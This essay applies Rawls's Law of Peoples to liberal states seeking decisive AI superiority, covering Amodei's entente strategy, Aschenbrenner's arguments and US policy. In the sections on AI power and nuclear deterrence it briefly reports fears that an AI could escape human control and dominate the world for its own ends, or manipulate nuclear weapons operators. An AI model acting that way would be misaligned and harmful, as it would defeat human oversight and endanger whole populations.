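# Rawls's Law of Peoples and the pursuit of decisive AI superiority by liberal states

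## What is Rawls's Law of Peoples?

The Law of Peoples is a theory by the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) of how societies ought to treat one another. His earlier book *A Theory of Justice* (1971) was about justice within a single society. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) asked what foreign policy a reasonably just liberal society should follow (pp. 10 and 83 of the Harvard edition). He answered with eight principles that, he argued, liberal societies and some non-liberal ones could all accept. Under these principles, societies respect one another as equals, stay out of one another's affairs and go to war only in self-defense.

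Rawls wrote before governments and companies began to compete for leadership in AI, so his theory applies to that competition indirectly. His principles are a standard for judging foreign policy, and a liberal state that seeks an overwhelming lead in AI is making foreign policy.

Rawls called the world he envisioned a "realistic utopia". It is utopian because it combines peace and justice to a degree never seen in history, and realistic because, he believed, people as they are could achieve it under better institutions (pp. 6–7). He thought that the great evils of history, including unjust war, religious persecution, starvation and genocide, result from political injustice, and that they would eventually disappear if societies removed the gravest injustices.

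### From one society to many

*A Theory of Justice* deals with the basic institutions of one democratic society, which Rawls assumed for the time being to be closed off from all others. To find principles of justice for that society, he used a thought experiment called the original position. Representatives of the citizens agree on the principles behind a "veil of ignorance", which means they do not know the wealth, social position or religion of the people they represent. Rawls argued that the principles they agree on are fair because no one can tilt them toward his own side.

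In 1971 Rawls dropped the assumption of a closed society only briefly, in a few pages on just war, where representatives of nations meet behind a similar veil of ignorance. Samuel Freeman (2007), in the chapter "The Law of Peoples" of his book *Rawls*, points out that even in this early sketch the national interest is a moral one. A just nation aims above all to preserve its own just institutions and does not seek power or economic gain for their own sake.

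Rawls developed the fuller theory over most of the 1990s. He gave a lecture called "The Law of Peoples" at Oxford on February 12, 1993, in a series for Amnesty, and published it as an essay the same year, but he was never satisfied with the essay (p. v). He reworked the material in three seminars at Princeton in April 1995 and completed the long version in 1997–1998. It was published in 1999 in one volume with an essay on public reason, his account of the kinds of argument that citizens owe one another in politics.

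Rawls's essay *The Law of Peoples* (1993) listed seven principles. The book of the same name lists eight, adding a duty to assist societies that live under unfavorable conditions, which the essay had discussed but not listed. The essay also distinguishes international law, which is an existing body of rules, from the Law of Peoples, which supplies principles for judging those rules. The encyclopedia entry *Law of Peoples* (Bernstein 2011) notes that Rawls also wanted to give a rationale for two changes in international law since the Second World War: it had narrowed the right of states to wage war, and it had begun to limit what they may do to their own populations.

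### Five kinds of society

A foreign policy needs some way of telling other societies apart. Rawls distinguished five kinds (pp. 4–5, 63):

- A liberal people has a reasonably just constitutional democracy. Its institutions secure basic rights and liberties, give them priority over other political aims, and make sure that all citizens have the means to use them.
- A decent people is not liberal, but it is peaceful, honors human rights and gives its members a real part in political decisions. Rawls described only one variety in detail, the decent hierarchical people, whose government consults its members through bodies that represent groups. He left room for others.
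- An outlaw state refuses to comply with the Law of Peoples. Some outlaw states treat their own advantage as reason enough for war. Others threaten nobody abroad but violate the human rights of people at home (p. 90).
- A burdened society has a history, an economy or social conditions that make it difficult or impossible to become liberal or decent.
- A benevolent absolutism honors human rights (or "most" of them, as Rawls put it on p. 63) but gives its members no meaningful role in political decisions.

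Rawls called liberal and decent peoples "well-ordered." They are the full members of his Society of Peoples, the group of societies that follow the Law of Peoples in their dealings with one another.

Rawls invented a decent people, Kazanistan, to show that such a people is at least imaginable (pp. 75–78). Kazanistan is an idealized Muslim society whose law does not separate religion from the state. Only Muslims can hold the higher political and judicial offices, but members of other religions practice their faith without fear, keep most other civic rights and serve in the armed forces, including in the higher ranks of command. The rulers have not sought empire or territory, partly because the country's theologians understand jihad as a spiritual and moral duty rather than a military one. Everyone belongs to a group represented by its own body, and the rulers must consider these bodies' views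 and answer their objections. Rawls imagined that such dissent had already led to important reforms in women's rights.

Rawls claimed that Kazanistan is decent, not perfectly just, and that something like it is the best we can realistically hope for. It is unjust by liberal standards, since it denies some of its members the highest offices because of their religion. He did not name an existing country that fits the description, but he thought the example had precedents and mentioned the Ottoman Empire's toleration of Jews and Christians. He added that if the standards are set very high, no actual liberal people exists either, though some democracies come closer than others (p. 75).

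### Why peoples and not states

Rawls calls the members of his international society "peoples" rather than "states", the usual term in writing on world politics, because he wanted actors that could have moral motives (pp. 17, 23–30).

A liberal people, as Rawls defined it, has three features. First, it has a reasonably just democratic government that answers to its citizens and serves their fundamental interests. This government does not pursue bureaucratic ambitions of its own, and large concentrations of private economic and corporate power do not secretly steer it (p. 24). Second, its citizens share what John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies", a readiness to live together under one government, whether this comes from language, history or something else. Third, it has a moral character, meaning that it offers other peoples fair terms of cooperation and keeps to them as long as it can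 be sure that the others will too.

A state, in Rawls's sense, lacks that moral character. He distinguished the rational from the reasonable. An actor is rational if it chooses effective means to its own ends, and reasonable if it also limits those ends by terms that others could accept as fair. Political realists, who see world politics as a permanent struggle for wealth and power, describe states as rational in this narrow way. For three centuries after the Thirty Years' War, international law suited such actors by allowing a state to go to war in pursuit of its policies and to treat its own population more or less as it liked. Rawls denied that any government has either power by right (pp. 25–27).

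How far an actual state differs from a people therefore depends on its aims and how it pursues them. Rawls wrote that the difference is "enormous" if a state ignores fair terms, cares about power above all, and has aims such as converting other societies to its religion, enlarging its empire, winning national glory or increasing its relative economic strength (p. 28).

Peoples also have an interest in protecting their territory, the safety of their citizens, their free institutions and their culture. They care about their standing and insist that others recognize them as equals. But a just people is fully prepared to grant others the same recognition, which Rawls called the crucial difference between peoples and states (p. 35).

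The distinction between peoples and states matters because Rawls wanted a peace that could last. States may keep the peace while the balance of power makes war unattractive, but they lose that reason for peace when the balance shifts. Peoples that follow the same fair rules for a long time, and see one another do so, come to trust one another and to value the rules themselves. Rawls called the result "stability for the right reasons" (pp. 44–45). As evidence that it is possible, he pointed out that firmly established liberal democracies have not fought one another since 1800 (p. 51).

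### The second original position

Rawls used the original position again to find the rules that peoples would accept (pp. 32–35). This time the parties represent whole peoples instead of individual citizens. He began with liberal peoples only.

All the representatives stand in the same position, and a veil of ignorance again limits what they know. They do not know the size of their people's territory or population, its strength relative to other peoples, the extent of its natural resources, or its level of economic development. They do know that they represent liberal societies, so they also know that conditions at home are good enough for constitutional democracy.

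Each representative then tries to do the best for his or her own people, which means securing the conditions under which that people can keep its institutions just, not getting as much wealth or power as possible. Freeman compares the representatives to trustees or legal guardians, because they act only for their own people and take no interest in how others fare. The outcome is fair because of the veil, not because the representatives are generous.

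Suppose, for example, that the representatives must agree on rules for trade among peoples. None of them knows whether their own people's economy is large or small, so none has a reason to insist on rules that favor large economies. Rawls concluded that all would agree to standards that keep the market free and competitive (p. 43). The veil also hides each people's relative strength. By the same reasoning, a representative whose people may be the weakest has no reason to grant privileges to the strongest.

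In the domestic case, Rawls had the parties compare whole rival theories of justice. In the international case, he gave the representatives of peoples a single list of principles, taken from the history and practice of international law, and argued that they would see no reason to depart from it. They would debate only how to interpret the principles (pp. 40–42). He also explained why they would reject two alternatives. One is utilitarianism, which holds that the right policy is the one with the greatest total benefit. No people would agree to it, because it could require one people to accept hardship whenever another gained more. The other is the old rule that a state may go to war for its interests. Liberal peoples would reject this rule because their needs give them nothing to fight one another about.

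### The eight principles and reciprocity

In plain words, the principles (p. 37) are these:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples must respect their freedom and independence.
2. Peoples keep their treaties and their other commitments.
3. Peoples are equal, and they are parties to the agreements that bind them.
4. Peoples do not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. Peoples may fight in self-defense, but may not start a war for any other reason.
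6. Peoples honor human rights.
7. Peoples observe limits on how they fight.
8. Peoples help others whose living conditions prevent them from having a just or decent political and social order.

Rawls regarded the list as incomplete and expected peoples to add rules for trade, federations and mutual help in famine and drought (p. 38). Some of the principles also have limits. For example, a government that gravely violates human rights cannot invoke its independence to avoid condemnation or, in extreme cases, intervention.

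The principles must also meet what Rawls called the criterion of reciprocity. Within one society, anyone who proposes terms of cooperation must believe that others could reasonably accept them as free and equal citizens, and not because they are dominated, manipulated, or under pressure from a weaker political or social position (p. 14). Likewise, a people that proposes a principle to other peoples must think it reasonable for them to accept it, and not only reasonable for itself to propose it (p. 57). Once the others have accepted, it must keep to the terms even when it could gain by breaking them (p. 35).

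The criterion of reciprocity requires more than consent. If a weak society signs a treaty with a powerful one because refusal would ruin it, its signature does not show that the terms are fair. To meet the criterion, the powerful society must believe that the weak one could reasonably accept the same terms as an equal with nothing to fear from refusing.

### Why decent peoples would agree

So far only liberal peoples have agreed to the principles, and principles that only liberals accept would be a poor guide to dealing with other peoples. Rawls therefore repeated the procedure with representatives of decent hierarchical peoples behind the veil of ignorance, and argued that they would adopt the same eight principles (pp. 68–70).

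Rawls's argument starts from what makes these peoples decent. They do not wage aggressive war, so their representatives respect the political order of other societies and accept an equal position for all parties as fair. At home they follow an idea of justice under which every member's good counts, so their representatives want to protect human rights. They also want security and independence, which the rules against war and intervention provide, and they value trade and, in times of need, help among peoples. None of this requires a society to treat its own members as equal citizens. Rawls thought a people that did not do so could still reasonably ask for equal treatment from other peoples, much as a hierarchical church and a self-governing one can both expect equal treatment when a government consults them.

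Liberal and decent peoples never bargain with each other. As Freeman notes, liberal peoples would choose these principles even for a world of only liberal societies, so the principles cannot be a compromise to keep non-liberal societies content. Rawls consulted decent peoples to assure liberal citizens that the principles behind their own foreign policy are also reasonable from a decent non-liberal point of view, not to prescribe principles of justice for decent peoples (p. 10).

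### Ideal and nonideal theory

Both agreements belong to what Rawls called ideal theory, which assumes that every society complies with the principles and that conditions are good enough for liberal or decent institutions. Nonideal theory covers cases where one of these assumptions fails. Some regimes, the outlaw states, refuse to comply, and well-ordered peoples have to decide how to deal with them. The right of self-defense applies here. Other societies are too poor or otherwise too disadvantaged to become well-ordered, and well-ordered peoples have to decide what kind of help they should get.

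Ideal theory gives nonideal theory its long-term goal, a world in which all societies accept and follow the Law of Peoples (pp. 89–90). Rawls argued that until this goal is clear at least in outline, nonideal theory has no standard for judging policies. The policies must be morally permissible, politically possible, and likely to work. In ideal theory, the duty of non-intervention can apply as written among well-ordered peoples. In nonideal theory, it needs exceptions because wars and grave violations of human rights are common, and any exception must be justified with the long-term goal in mind.

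The rules still apply to all other peoples when outlaw states exist. Rawls wrote that the ideal conception guides well-ordered peoples both in how they treat one another and in how they deal with societies that are not well-ordered (p. 89). A liberal people that faces an outlaw state still owes Kazanistan respect for its independence and equality.

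## What would decisive AI superiority be, and who proposes to seek it?

A country can be slightly ahead of others in AI, or so far ahead that they are at its mercy. Politicians and executives use words such as "leadership", "superiority" and "dominance" for both. Rawls's principles concern how peoples treat one another, so what matters about an advantage is what its holder could do to others. There are three levels:

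- An AI lead means having better AI than other countries, by any margin.
- AI-based military superiority means an advantage that would probably win a war but leaves other countries able to deter an attack.
- Decisive AI superiority means an advantage so large that no other country or coalition could resist its holder's coercion.

A country's military superiority is decisive if no other country can deter it from attacking by threatening to do too much harm. The United States would very probably defeat North Korea in a war, for example, but it does not have decisive superiority, because North Korea can deter an attack with the threat of killing a great many people in South Korea before it lost.

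The idea of decisive superiority goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human abilities, he used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources great enough to make complete world domination possible. Decisive AI superiority is this idea applied to a state. Both terms describe what the holder could do, so a state could have such power for decades without threatening anyone.

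### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only for a time, by securing its supply chain, building larger systems quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share its benefits with countries that support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy.

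Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work on their own for days or weeks. Their developer could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The entente strategy starts with a lead in AI and aims for at least military superiority. It is unclear whether it aims for more. Amodei wants democracies to be strong enough that autocracies cannot conquer or sabotage them, and military superiority, or perhaps even parity, would be enough for that. But he also wants the coalition to isolate its worst adversaries until they prefer to give up competing with it. He describes the best outcome as an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. An adversary that could still deter an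 attack could refuse to give up, so the plan needs either very attractive benefits or something close to decisive superiority.

Amodei does describe one kind of power that its targets could not resist. He thinks democratic governments may be able to offer information and AI services that autocracies lack the technical ability to block or monitor.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the strategy as fundamentally flawed and against US security interests. He reports that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, call it the "entente", while others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". If he is right, some people in these circles already see it as a plan for decisive superiority.

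Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he imagined one country's military controlling the whole "country of geniuses" while other countries had nothing comparable. He wrote that the other countries could no more defend themselves than mice could in a war against humans. This is decisive superiority, and he treats it as a danger, above all if the Chinese government achieves it. In response, he argues that democracies must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily. The two verbs describe different goals, because outclassing a rival ends the balance of power that matching it would preserve.

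Amodei says that if the United States and its allies became predominant in powerful AI, they could also contain autocracies and limit those governments' use of AI for totalitarian control. That takes more power than self-defense, because the coalition would have to influence how other governments treat their own people.

Amodei ranks democracies second on his list of dangers, after the Chinese Communist Party, because they might use such power against their own citizens. Most of the limits he proposes are therefore domestic, such as a ban on using AI for mass surveillance and propaganda at home. He also proposes an international taboo on the worst abuses, including certain offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons, which would give foreigners some protection.

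In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared a country with powerful AI to an army of Second World War Marines, and a country three years behind it to an army of medieval swordsmen. He again called for a coalition of democracies, whose members would share chips, defend one another and keep full authority over their own affairs. The coalition would try to make staying outside less and less attractive. He did not specify how far ahead the coalition should be.

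Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) proposes a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in the most advanced AI. Anthropic expects such a lead to help democracies get favorable terms from authoritarian states. Taken literally, the goal is only a lead in AI, and how much power it would bring depends on how fast AI and military technology are advancing.

### Aschenbrenner's decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI-focused investment firm, makes the clearest case for decisive superiority. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". He argued that the free world must preserve its preeminence over the authoritarian powers and that its survival is at stake. He also expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running its own project to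 build superhuman AI.

His model is the 1991 Gulf War. According to *AGI as National Security*, an anonymous summary of his argument, the war showed how completely an army with a 20 to 30 year lead in technology can defeat one of similar size. On this view, a lead in superintelligence would be far more decisive and might even neutralize an enemy's nuclear weapons. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War cannot show that a technological lead would defeat a country that has them.

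In an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach 2026), Aschenbrenner said that the AI contest with China will determine whether liberal democracy survives, whether the Chinese Communist Party survives, and what the world order will be for the next century.

### The language of dominance in US policy

A White House executive order of January 2025 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "global AI dominance". It gave national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing as the reasons. The order also uses the milder word "leadership", apparently to mean the same thing.

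The word "sustain" suggests that "dominance" in the order meant something weaker than decisive superiority, most likely a clear technological and commercial lead. A country can sustain only what it already has, and in January 2025 the United States could not use AI to coerce every other country. But the order also says "enhance", which sets no upper limit on how large the lead could become.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 carries out this policy, as the law firm Wiley explains in *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders to Promote Innovation*. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden, lists the plan's three parts as faster innovation, more domestic infrastructure, and leadership in AI diplomacy and security. In a related order on exporting American AI, the White House sought to spread US technology abroad so that other countries would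 depend less on AI from America's adversaries. These are mostly the aims of a country that wants a large market share.

A later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, is mainly about removing burdensome state laws. It repeats the phrase "global AI dominance" and adds that the United States must win the AI race, but its statement of policy does not explain what winning would mean. Anthropic also uses the word "race", but warns that it can wrongly suggest a finish line. It expects a continuing contest for advantage in which neither side wins permanently.

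US policy therefore calls for an advantage in AI without specifying how large it should be. An official could cite the same sentence to support a commercial lead, a stronger military or an attempt at decisive superiority.

### How large is the lead, and what is it worth?

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for the export controls that its estimate supports.

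The gap in computing power is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls.

This large advantage in hardware has produced a lead of only months in models. Anthropic blames loopholes in the export controls and "distillation attacks", in which a developer uses the answers of a stronger model to train its own. If governments could stop both, the lead might grow. But the same facts also support the view that knowledge about AI spreads quickly and leads are hard to keep. Even Amodei expects that withholding chips can slow China for only a few years, because it will eventually build its own.

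The military advantage from a lead of months or years would depend on how much AI sped up research. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of discoveries into a decade, according to AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness* page. At that pace, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress, roughly the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War, and a six-month lead would equal five years. If progress only doubled in speed, a two-year lead would equal four years.

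This arithmetic assumes that armed forces can use new discoveries as fast as AI makes them. That may be nearly true for software. Anthropic argues that a government could field a new targeting or drone-coordination capability in weeks rather than years. Factories, missiles and submarines take longer to build, and Amodei allows in his definition of powerful AI that the physical world may limit its speed.

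The believers expect a much larger lead mainly because each generation of AI models helps design the next, so the country in front may pull further ahead. Amodei calls this the risk of a "runaway advantage", and in January 2026 he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successors without human help. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was already doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, though Amodei points out that writing all the code is not a software engineer's whole job. If he is right about the runaway advantage, a state that seeks only a modest lead could end up with decisive superiority.

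The strongest recent evidence that AI brings usable power comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities on its own and combine them into an attack. Anthropic says the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A Chinese security analyst compared the gap between China and its rival to the gap between swords and a Gatling gun.

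So for a time, one company had a powerful tool and could choose who else got it. But the Firefox example is about defense, and breaking into computer networks is far from forcing a government to obey. Amodei argues that improved defenses would not reassure a country with weaker AI, because the side with better AI can still win even if attack and defense are evenly balanced between sides with equally good AI.

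A state that wins the AI race has decisive superiority only if it can also control its AI. Aschenbrenner says that reliably controlling AI much smarter than humans is an unsolved technical problem, though he thinks it is solvable. Amodei sees ample evidence that present systems are unpredictable and hard to control, and he fears that an AI "country of geniuses" might dominate the world for its own ends.

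### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

Nuclear weapons are the greatest obstacle to decisive superiority. A country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after any attack can resist coercion, however inferior its other forces are. An opponent would have decisive superiority over that country only if it could prevent the retaliation or find a way around it.

Amodei is "not totally sure" that nuclear deterrence would hold. He suggests that powerful AI might manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, attack the satellites that detect missile launches, or find nuclear submarines so that an attacker could destroy them. According to the anonymous summary, Aschenbrenner's case relies on advanced sensors, drone swarms and impenetrable missile defenses.

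An attacker could also avoid giving its victim a clear occasion to retaliate. Amodei imagines one country using surveillance and propaganda to take over another so gradually that there is never an obvious moment for a nuclear response. Or the attacker might send a swarm of drones and bet that the victim would rather lose the war than start a nuclear one.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. An attempt to disarm a nuclear power must succeed almost completely, because a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities. The attacker also cannot rehearse the operation against the real enemy, and the defender can adapt. Amodei recommends that nuclear-armed democracies protect their deterrents against AI, and their adversaries could do the same. He concedes that the methods he lists may not be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to assume they aren't.

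Amodei and Aschenbrenner are speculating about what future systems could do, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not establish whether they are right. It shows that the United States leads in AI and that AI can already be a powerful tool in cyber operations. Military superiority is plausible if that lead grows. Decisive superiority over a nuclear-armed rival is still conjecture and would depend on very fast progress, reliable control and a way to deal with retaliation.

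Most countries, however, have no nuclear weapons. A state could become able to coerce them long before it could coerce a nuclear power, unless a nuclear-armed ally was willing to defend them. Countries outside the race may therefore be the first to lose the ability to resist its winner.

### A case with three countries

Suppose there are three countries: L, O and Kazanistan. L is a liberal people with the most advanced AI in the world. O is an outlaw state whose AI is several months behind. O has attacked its neighbors before, and L's government has good reason to think it would use superior AI to do so again. L therefore races to build an overwhelming advantage in AI. It wants to be safe and does not seek anyone's territory.

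Kazanistan is Rawls's imagined example of a decent people. It threatens no one. In this version, it also has no advanced AI industry, nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed ally.

Proposals for an AI race usually divide the world into democracies and autocracies, and Kazanistan fits neither group well. It is not a democracy, but its government consults its members and respects human rights. Amodei does recognize some differences among non-democratic countries. He considers those without leading AI companies a lesser risk than China, and notes that most of them are also less repressive. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critique of Amodei, objects to the division itself. It argues that a government can be authoritarian at home without being a danger abroad, so countries should be judged by whether they are aggressive.

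O and Kazanistan are very different by that test. Rawls would agree, although aggression is not his only test for an outlaw state. O is aggressive in this example so that L's fear of it is reasonable.

Now suppose that L achieves decisive superiority. Its AI can disable O's networks, defeat O's forces and influence O's population. L built these capabilities because of O, but they would work equally well against Kazanistan, which has done nothing wrong. Before the race, Kazanistan could count on an invader expecting heavy losses, or on L and O each trying to stop the other from conquering it. After L's victory it has neither protection, and its independence depends on L's restraint.

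## Which non-liberal countries does Rawls protect, and why?

Kazanistan has the full protection of the Law of Peoples because it is a decent people. Most of the real countries that an AI race would affect are neither liberal democracies nor obviously decent. Rawls protects such countries too, to a degree that depends on how they behave abroad and how they treat people at home.

### The two criteria of decency

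Under the first criterion (p. 64), a decent society has no aggressive aims and pursues its goals through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means. It may seek influence abroad, but only in ways that respect the independence of other societies, including their religious and civil liberties.

The second criterion concerns institutions at home, and it has three parts (pp. 65–67):

- The legal system secures human rights for every member of the society.
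- The law gives everyone in the territory real moral duties. People can see that it fits their shared idea of the common good, so they don't obey only out of fear.
- Judges and officials sincerely and "not unreasonably" believe that the law serves this common good, and they are willing to defend it in public.

A decent society needs a system of consultation like Kazanistan's, but not elections in which every citizen has a vote. Dissenters who find an official answer unsatisfactory may protest again, and officials then owe them a fuller answer (p. 72). Rawls called a regime paternalistic, not decent, if its officials dismiss critics as too ignorant to understand. He suggested that when a group has long been oppressed, as women have been in some societies, most members of the bodies representing it might be people who suffered the abuse themselves (p. 75).

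Rawls's list of human rights is short (p. 65). It includes the right to life, which covers security and the means of subsistence, and freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation. It also includes enough freedom of conscience for people to practice their religion, personal property, and formal equality, under which courts treat similar cases alike.

He did not present this list as complete. In a footnote he counted Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) as human rights proper, subject to some questions of interpretation (p. 80). Those articles prohibit torture and arbitrary arrest and guarantee fair trials. That range excludes freedom of expression (Article 19), freedom of assembly (Article 20) and the right to take part in government (Article 21). So a country could ban opposition parties and still respect human rights in Rawls's sense, but it could not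 jail their members without a fair trial.

Even this short list includes Article 12, which prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy, so a government that used AI to watch its whole population might violate human rights.

### What toleration requires

Rawls holds that liberal peoples must tolerate decent ones (p. 59). This means that a liberal people may not use military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make a decent people change its ways. It must also recognize the decent people as an equal member of the Society of Peoples, with rights and duties, including the duty to give other peoples reasons for its actions that they can share.

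Liberal peoples can tolerate decent peoples and still criticize them. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls wrote that liberal peoples have every right to object to the institutions of decent societies (p. 84). He only ruled out backing the objections with sanctions. Yet Kok-Chor Tan (2005), in *International Toleration*, reads Rawls as limiting how liberal peoples may judge decent peoples as well as what they may do to them, and Mortimer Sellers (2000), in a review also titled *The Law of Peoples*, attributes to Rawls the belief that all criticism is counterproductive.

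Rawls thought it begs the question to say, as many liberals would, that non-liberal societies are always open to some kind of sanction because they fail to treat people as free and equal (p. 60). A Law of Peoples is supposed to determine when injustice at home gives outsiders a right to impose sanctions, so liberals can't assume the answer at the start.

Rawls's own reasons for protecting decent societies are mostly about respect. He thinks it is good for people to be attached to their culture and to take part in its public life (p. 61). If liberal peoples treat a decent society as inferior, they may wound its members' self-respect and leave them bitter. Rawls considers mutual respect among peoples important enough to outweigh the lack of liberal justice inside decent societies (p. 62).

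Rawls also expected respect to encourage reform. Decent societies allow dissent, so they can change from within, and if liberal democracy is better, as Rawls believed, their members may come to see its advantages (p. 62). Sellers predicts the opposite, arguing that when liberal governments hide their disapproval, they discourage reformers in authoritarian countries and spare bad governments criticism that might have led them to reform. Neither offers much evidence. Rawls's prediction is plausible for a country like Kazanistan, whose officials already answer their critics, but much less plausible for a government that jails them. The argument from respect is stronger because it would hold even if no decent society ever became liberal.

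A liberal people might still want its neighbors to be democracies for its own security. Rawls defines decent peoples as peaceful, but a real government that meets his definition may not stay peaceful. Consultation slows a move toward war by giving opponents a chance to object, but rulers whom the public cannot vote out have less to lose from an unpopular war. This risk is a reason to watch how a decent people behaves, but not to treat it as an enemy.

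### Does equality belong to persons or to peoples?

Cosmopolitans reject this kind of toleration because they think justice and equality ultimately concern individual people. Kazanistan's government bars its Christian citizens from the highest offices, then demands equal standing abroad in their name. On the cosmopolitan view, liberals who accept this demand side with the rulers against the citizens whom those rulers treat as less than equal.

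The objection draws on how liberals practice toleration at home. A liberal state tolerates religions that reject liberal ideas, but only within a constitution that protects everyone's rights. Abroad, Rawls would tolerate governments that reject such a constitution altogether. Kok-Chor Tan concludes that only liberal societies meet the standard for toleration, and he lists Charles Beitz, Andrew Kuper and Thomas Pogge among the other critics. Pogge argued that anyone who accepts Rawls's theory of domestic justice should want the parties to a global original position to represent persons, not peoples (quoted in Jenkins 2005, *Being Liberal Abroad*).

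In *The Rawlsian Theory of International Law*, the legal scholar Fernando Tesón (1995) criticizes the 1993 version of the theory on similar grounds, calling it too forgiving of serious oppression. His example is the military dictatorship that took power in Argentina in 1976. The regime justified itself with a "Western and Christian" worldview, and Tesón does not doubt that its leaders believed in it. But he argues that free speech is either a right or it isn't, regardless of how sincere the censors are. He also points out that Rawls gave his lecture for Amnesty, whose main work is to get peaceful dissenters out of prison, and that Amnesty would be largely out of business if governments adopted Rawls's principles.

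Rawls's book answers part of this. Officials' sincerity is not enough, because Rawls thought they could not reasonably believe they were following a common good idea of justice while systematically violating human rights (pp. 66–67). A dictatorship that tortures and kills its opponents therefore fails the test, whatever its officials believe. A decent government also may not imprison people arbitrarily, so Amnesty would still have much work to do.

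The objection does hold for censorship, because dissent in a decent society has to stay within the society's basic idea of the common good (p. 72). Jenkins acknowledges that people who reject that idea can only emigrate.

Sellers traces the error to the word "peoples". He argues that an unrepresentative government represents only its own interest in power, wealth and survival, so it has no authority to consent on behalf of its subjects. Tesón adds that unelected rulers would favor a strong rule against intervention because it helps keep them in office.

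Rawls answered the demand for equality within countries by arguing that equality between institutions does not require equality inside them. He compared countries to universities as well as to churches. Some universities choose their presidents through consultation and others let every member vote, but it is still proper to treat them as equals in some matters (pp. 69–70).

The comparison is limited because a student who dislikes one university can apply to another, while a member of a religious minority can leave Kazanistan only if another country will take her. Rawls did require decent societies to allow emigration and help with it. He answered the objection that this is useless without a right to enter another country by saying that many rights, such as the right to marry, depend on someone else's cooperation (p. 74). But the cases differ, because someone who can't emigrate remains under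 a government that ranks her below her neighbors, and someone who can't find a spouse isn't put in that position.

Jenkins offers a better defense, denying Beitz's charge that Rawls gave societies a moral status separate from that of their members. On her reading, Rawls cared about persons and wanted principles that they could endorse, including people whose political ideals come from a non-liberal religion. A liberal state that pushes its own institutions on them doesn't respect them as free and equal either. Her defense works only if people in decent societies really do endorse their institutions. Rawls could stipulate this for Kazanistan, his imaginary example, but in a real country someone would have to find out, which is difficult when people cannot speak freely.

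Liberal peoples also have their own reason to keep the international principles minimal. If those principles included every liberal right, other countries would gain a say in matters such as how each democracy balances free speech against security. Citizens of a democracy may prefer to settle such matters themselves.

Rawls never showed that a country can protect human rights for long without democracy. He admitted that this might be impossible (p. 75), and that if history showed it was, the case for liberal democracy would be made (p. 79). Tesón thinks history has already shown this, because no enlightened despot has ever respected human rights. The cosmopolitans still have to explain what follows once a liberal people stops recognizing Kazanistan as an equal.

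The critics are much milder about intervention than their theory might suggest. Tesón would allow humanitarian intervention only against outlaw tyrannies and would use peaceful diplomatic pressure on hierarchical societies. Kok-Chor Tan argues that cosmopolitan toleration need not lead to much intervention. Sellers accepts that some non-liberal states may deserve the protection of the eight principles, although their governments deserve no praise. None of these positions permits a liberal state to make Kazanistan helpless. Cosmopolitans have a further reason to object, because the people of Kazanistan would then be at the mercy of a government they cannot vote for at all.

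### Countries that fall short of decency

Rawls also protects some countries that are not decent. A benevolent absolutism honors human rights but denies its members a political role, so the political theorist Huseby places it outside the Society of Peoples. But Rawls gave a right of self-defense to any society that is not aggressive and honors human rights (p. 92). He also held that respect for human rights is enough to rule out forceful intervention, including economic and diplomatic sanctions (p. 80). The rulers of a benevolent absolutism can therefore insist that others leave their country alone, though not that others recognize them as equals.

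An outlaw state has much less protection, even if it threatens no one. In a footnote, Rawls called peaceful states outlaws if they violate the human rights of certain minorities as a matter of policy, and said that they may be subject to some kind of intervention in severe cases (p. 90).

| Kind of society | Equal member? | Protection from forceful intervention | Right of self-defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
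| Decent people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benevolent absolutism | No | Yes, if it honors human rights | Yes |
| Outlaw state that violates human rights but threatens no one | No | Not in severe cases | Rawls did not grant one |
| Aggressive outlaw state | No | No | No |

Rawls was vague about the boundary between a benevolent absolutism and an outlaw state, which is the most important boundary for many authoritarian countries. A benevolent absolutism may honor only "most" human rights, and he did not say how many violations would make a country an outlaw state.

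### Applying the criteria to real countries

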